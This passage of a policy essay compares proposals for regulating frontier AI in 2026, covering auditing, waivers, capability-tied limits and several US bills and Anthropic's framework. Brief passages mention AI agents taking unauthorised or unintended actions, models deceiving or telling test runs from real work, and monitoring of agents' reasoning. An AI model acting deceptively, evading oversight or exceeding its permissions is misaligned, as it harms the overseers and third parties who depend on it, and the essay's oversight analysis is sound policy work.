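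Anthropic also has commercial reasons to favor its own proposal, which would require a safety framework, a detailed report with each major release, a risk report every six months and outside evaluation. Anthropic already does most of this, so complying would cost more for rivals that are less careful. Whirlpool lobbied for tougher refrigerator standards for much the same reason. A regulator can still learn from such a company what is feasible, provided the regulator checks the details of what the company drafts.

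OpenAI opposed SB 1047, arguing in part that regulation should be left to the federal government. Now that the federal government is considering it, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman have called for standards to ensure that people "remain in control of the future", as Hashim and colleagues report. Meta has been more consistent in its opposition. It opposed SB 1047, saying the bill would discourage open releases, and later refused to sign the EU's code of practice.

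A company's response to a specific clause is better evidence of its position than a general call for standards, which commits it to very little. Legislators have also had to be more specific. Scott Peters, a Democrat who signed Lofgren's letter in 2024, supported the FRONTIER Act in July 2026, saying that researchers and civil society groups had improved an earlier draft.

### Results, methods and the move from principles to rules

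The history of scrubbers and exhaust limits supports rules that set a result and leave the method open, so long as the regulator can measure the result. AI regulators can measure results for only some risks. Schuett, Anderljung and their co-authors advise governments to start with a broad duty to keep systems safe, and only later add specific rules, such as requiring tests for dangerous capabilities using a named protocol. In the meantime, they say, governments should urgently build up regulators' expertise. They base this advice on the assumptions that nobody yet understands the risks of frontier AI well, that many safety practices are still new, and that developers are in the best position to improve those practices.

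The three assumptions don't hold equally for every risk, so governments can move to rules in stages. Companies have long known how to limit who can copy a sensitive file, so a government could probably write detailed rules for protecting model weights today. It could also require a cyber capability test with tasks that can be replaced. For loss of control, it would have to start by requiring companies to argue that their systems are safe.

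The plan's weak point is the regulator. A vague principle enforced by an agency with few experts is close to no rule at all, and the EU's AI Office is thinly staffed. The principles may also never be replaced by specific rules, because developers will be comfortable with them and the agency will have other work. Congress could set deadlines for the first specific rules, as it did when it ordered new rules for small aircraft and reactors.

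### Schedules, deadlines and waivers

A standard that tightens on a schedule keeps rewarding research after firms have met the first limit. The two peaks in emissions patents fit this idea but don't prove it. Fixed dates suit AI poorly because nobody can say what models will be able to do in 2029. Legislators could instead tie each step to capability so that, for example, a model that completes a certain cyber range must meet a tighter limit.

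Suppose that the limit on unauthorised actions is 1 in 1,000 runs for today's agents and becomes 1 in 10,000 once a model can attack a hardened network unaided. By the same arithmetic as before, a developer would need about 30,000 clean runs to be reasonably confident of meeting the tighter limit, since

(1 − 0.0001)^30,000 ≈ 0.05

At $168 a run, the test's 30,000 runs would cost about $5 million, which a company that spends $1 billion a year on research can afford. It would be harder to make runs that the model can't distinguish from real work. A scheduled limit would give developers a reason to solve that problem well before the limit took effect.

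A government could probably enforce a deadline more easily against AI developers than it could against carmakers in the 1970s. If regulators blocked one company's model, customers could use a competitor's, so enforcement would harm the public less than closing car plants would have. This would not hold if every developer failed the same test, or if the government itself depended on the blocked model.

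Waivers should go to firms that try something better. The EPA intended its innovation waivers for such firms but ran the program badly. The SANDBOX Act, which Senator Ted Cruz introduced in September 2025, would let AI companies apply for temporary relief from federal regulations that get in their way. *The SANDBOX Act Uses AI Policy as a Trojan Horse*, from the Center for American Progress, describes this as an unprecedented mechanism for broad deregulation. The concern is reasonable because relief from whatever rule a company finds inconvenient gives it no reason to invent a safer method.

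A waiver that helped research would be much narrower. If a law required a second model to read every agent's written reasoning, a developer with a promising way to monitor internal activity could apply to use that method instead for a year. The developer would have to run both systems on a sample of tasks and share the comparison with the regulator. Developers could not use this waiver to escape the rule, and regulators would learn whether the rule should change.

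### Who updates the rule, and when it lapses

OSHA's old exposure limits show how badly an agency can fail to update its rules, and Congress is no quicker on AI. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported in September that none of those bills had reached the House floor. A frontier AI law therefore needs to let someone other than Congress change the tests and thresholds, ideally within months. The FAA, which approves technical standards for small aircraft separately from its regulations, is a good model.

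State legislatures can also update AI requirements, unless a federal law preempts them, meaning that it cancels state laws on the same subject. Illinois requires independent audits although Congress doesn't, and other states can copy the requirement if it works. If a federal law preempted state laws and gave no agency the power to set standards, firms would face the same rule until Congress acted again.

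An expiry date makes legislators reconsider a rule, which is appealing when the technology moves fast, but firms that expect the rule to lapse have less reason to do research to meet it, just as they do when they expect weak enforcement. According to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), two key sections of the June 2026 draft that became the FRONTIER Act, including the one on audits, would have lapsed after three years. An audit firm would also hesitate to train people for a market that might last only three years.

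A better design would keep the developer's obligation to test but let each approved test lapse, for example after a year, unless the agency renewed it. Regulators could then drop an obsolete cyber range by doing nothing, whereas they have to act to remove an outdated rule on workplace chemicals.

### Who tests, and who pays

A developer that chooses and pays its own evaluator has influence over the result. The best evidence comes from Gujarat, an Indian state where industrial plants had to hire auditors to measure their pollution. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues randomly assigned plants to either that system or a new one. Under the new system, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool and had other people recheck some of the readings. Under the old system, auditors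 often reported pollution just below the legal limit when it was above it. The new system made such false reports about 80% less likely, and the plants then cut their pollution.

This is a proper experiment, which is rare in the study of regulation. Its results carry over to AI imperfectly, because a second auditor can measure the same chimney again, while two evaluators may honestly disagree about the risk of losing control of a model. Assigning evaluators at random and paying them from a common pool should still help, since this removes their motive to please the developer. Anthropic's framework includes both as options, along with a cooling-off period before an evaluator's staff can take jobs at a developer.

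Clark and Hadfield's proposal for regulatory markets would give private evaluators a larger role. The government would set the outcomes it wants and license private regulators, and developers would have to choose one and buy its services. These regulators could write detailed requirements, change them quickly and sell the same service in several countries. They would also have a reason to invent cheaper ways of checking safety. The government would measure whether each regulator's clients met the outcomes and withdraw the licence of any regulator whose clients did not.

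Jack Clark later co-founded Anthropic, and Amodei's essay lists regulatory markets as one way to organise testing. The scheme works only if the government can tell a strict private regulator from a lenient one. For cyberattacks, it could compare how well each regulator's clients resist expert testers. For loss of control, it would have little to compare until something went wrong, so private regulators might compete on leniency for years before anyone noticed. A single government evaluator avoids that competition but removes the reason to invent better methods, and governments struggle to hire people whom AI companies pay far more.

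### Room for research, sharing and public money

A law that treated every deceptive model as a reportable failure could discourage experiments that safety depends on, such as training a model to deceive in order to test auditors. Anthropic's framework avoids this by excluding deception that appears in an evaluation designed to elicit it. A general exemption for research would be too broad, since several of the summer's incidents happened during internal testing. An exemption that required containment, such as no live internet connection, would fit those incidents better.

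Researchers at competing companies may also fear that sharing findings would violate antitrust law. The carmakers' history suggests that both cooperation and a ban on it can slow research. In July, Schiff and the Republican Senator Jim Banks introduced a bill that would let AI developers share information about security threats and coordinate their responses. The bill includes protections against anti-competitive conduct and would allow the Attorney General to seek injunctions (Office of Sen. Adam Schiff, 2026). It mainly addresses attacks by foreign adversaries, such as copying a model through its outputs. A bill for alignment would also have to cover failed tests and newly discovered forms of cheating. Like the carmakers' consent decree, it could restrict joint statements to regulators.

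Public money paid for the prototype scrubbers and AISI's cyber ranges, and regulators could use what both produced. According to IAPP's *A view from DC*, the June draft of the FRONTIER Act would have given the federal AI centre $100 million a year to set standards and oversee audits. That is a tenth of the research spending at which Anthropic's framework would cover a developer, but far more than the EU's AI Office offered for outside help. Governments should probably fund measurement before imposing requirements that rely on it, as the EU's late standards suggest.

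### The proposals of late 2026

Congress had three serious frontier AI bills before it in early December. The FRONTIER Act began as a joint bill by Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, but Obernolte is not formally on Trahan's revised version. Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act in the Senate. Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published an outline of the SAFE AI Act in November and then a discussion draft. Maloy, the only Republican of the three, said companies should be able to show "they've done their homework" before wide release (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026).

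Anthropic's June framework is a public list of recommendations and options. Its draft bill is a confidential text that the company circulated to lawmakers, and Politico published it in October.

| Proposal | What developers must meet | Who tests | How the government can stop a model | Who can tighten the rules |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | No binding federal safety standard | Independent verification organisations | Power to block dangerous models | New Commerce regulator for evaluations, and the states |
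| MONITOR Act | Approval before release | Independent verification organisations | Refuse approval | New Commerce regulator, and the states |
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Standards set by the government | Government evaluators inside the company | Commerce Secretary blocks release | New Commerce regulator, and the states |
| Anthropic's framework | The developer's own published framework | Independent evaluator, perhaps a government one later | Options, from fines to restricting a released model | An agency, and the states unless federal law is at least as strict |
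| Anthropic's leaked draft | Duties to assess and report risks, with no government safety standard | Evaluators who certify themselves | Commerce asks a federal court | Congress |

None of the five sets a numerical target for developers or raises its requirements on a fixed schedule. The SAFE AI Act comes closest to forcing new work. As Hashim and colleagues describe the draft, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body, could limit how fast developers increase capabilities and require a specified level of human oversight. CAISI could in effect ban fully automated AI research. Such a ban might also slow alignment research, because researchers increasingly use AI for that work. CAISI would have to decide whether to treat a model that improves safety tests differently from one that designs its successor, though the same model can often do both.

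The SAFE draft would also make developers liable when their models take unintended actions against third parties, which would give them a reason to exceed the government's standards, as the threat of lawsuits seems to have done for medical device makers. The draft's weakness is that most of its provisions would start 18 months after enactment, though the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency halts almost at once. If the computation needed for a given performance still halves every eight months, a model that takes 10^26 operations today would take about 2 × 10^25 by then. Such a delay is normal for car rules, and this one would at least give CAISI time to hire.

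MONITOR relies on a licence, so a developer that can't persuade the regulator can't release its model. This creates the strongest incentive for developers to produce evidence, but also the largest risk of delay if the regulator is slow. Statistical evidence on medical devices suggests that approval rules deter small and inexperienced firms the most. Frontier AI developers are neither small nor inexperienced, but the companies that want to sell them new safety tools may be.

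FRONTIER is the least prescriptive of the three bills and relies on auditors. The July version would have fined developers up to $1 million per violation per day, according to *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), a summary by Trahan's office. A violation that lasted a year could cost $365 million, compared with at most $1 million under SB 53. The Government Accountability Office would have reported every year on whether the auditors were still independent of the industry, which is a sensible way to catch the problem Gujarat had. But the Commerce Secretary would have appointed the under secretary in charge without Senate confirmation, as *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* points out. An administration that disliked the law could appoint someone who wouldn't enforce it.

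The leaked draft follows the framework's proposals only in part, although Anthropic's spokesperson said that it represents them. The draft adopts court enforcement, which the framework offers as one possible safeguard against overreach. But the framework suggests standards and perhaps licences for evaluators, whereas the draft only requires them to register and certify themselves. According to both Hashim and Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), developers could pay the evaluators as long as the fee didn't depend on the result, and evaluators would have 72 hours to report an imminent danger. The draft would also cancel state frontier laws such as SB 53 without letting Commerce set safety standards. Nat Purser of AVERI, a nonprofit that works on AI auditing, said that a law which preempts the states should at least create "a federal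 regulatory regime that can evolve in time".

The court procedure is the draft's largest departure from Amodei's aviation analogy. The FAA can ground an aircraft by its own order, and the owner appeals afterwards. Under the draft, Commerce would first have to convince a judge that the model posed an imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage. The judge would owe no deference to Commerce or the evaluators, and would have to weigh the harm that a block would do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, notes that the draft doesn't tell the judge to weigh the harm of leaving the model available. A developer that read these terms would think a block unlikely, and in the economic models that expectation reduces safety research.

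Anthropic has reason to fear discretionary power, since the Pentagon labelled it a supply-chain risk after it sought limits on military uses of its models. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz concluded that the company is more afraid of enforcement against itself than of weak enforcement against everyone. Anthropic's own framework mentions one way to guard against a vindictive regulator without making blocks so rare, which is to let the agency act at once but have its order lapse after a set period unless a court upholds it. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the company said after the criticism that it would revise the draft. Its head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, conceded that the language on preemption was "not precise enough".
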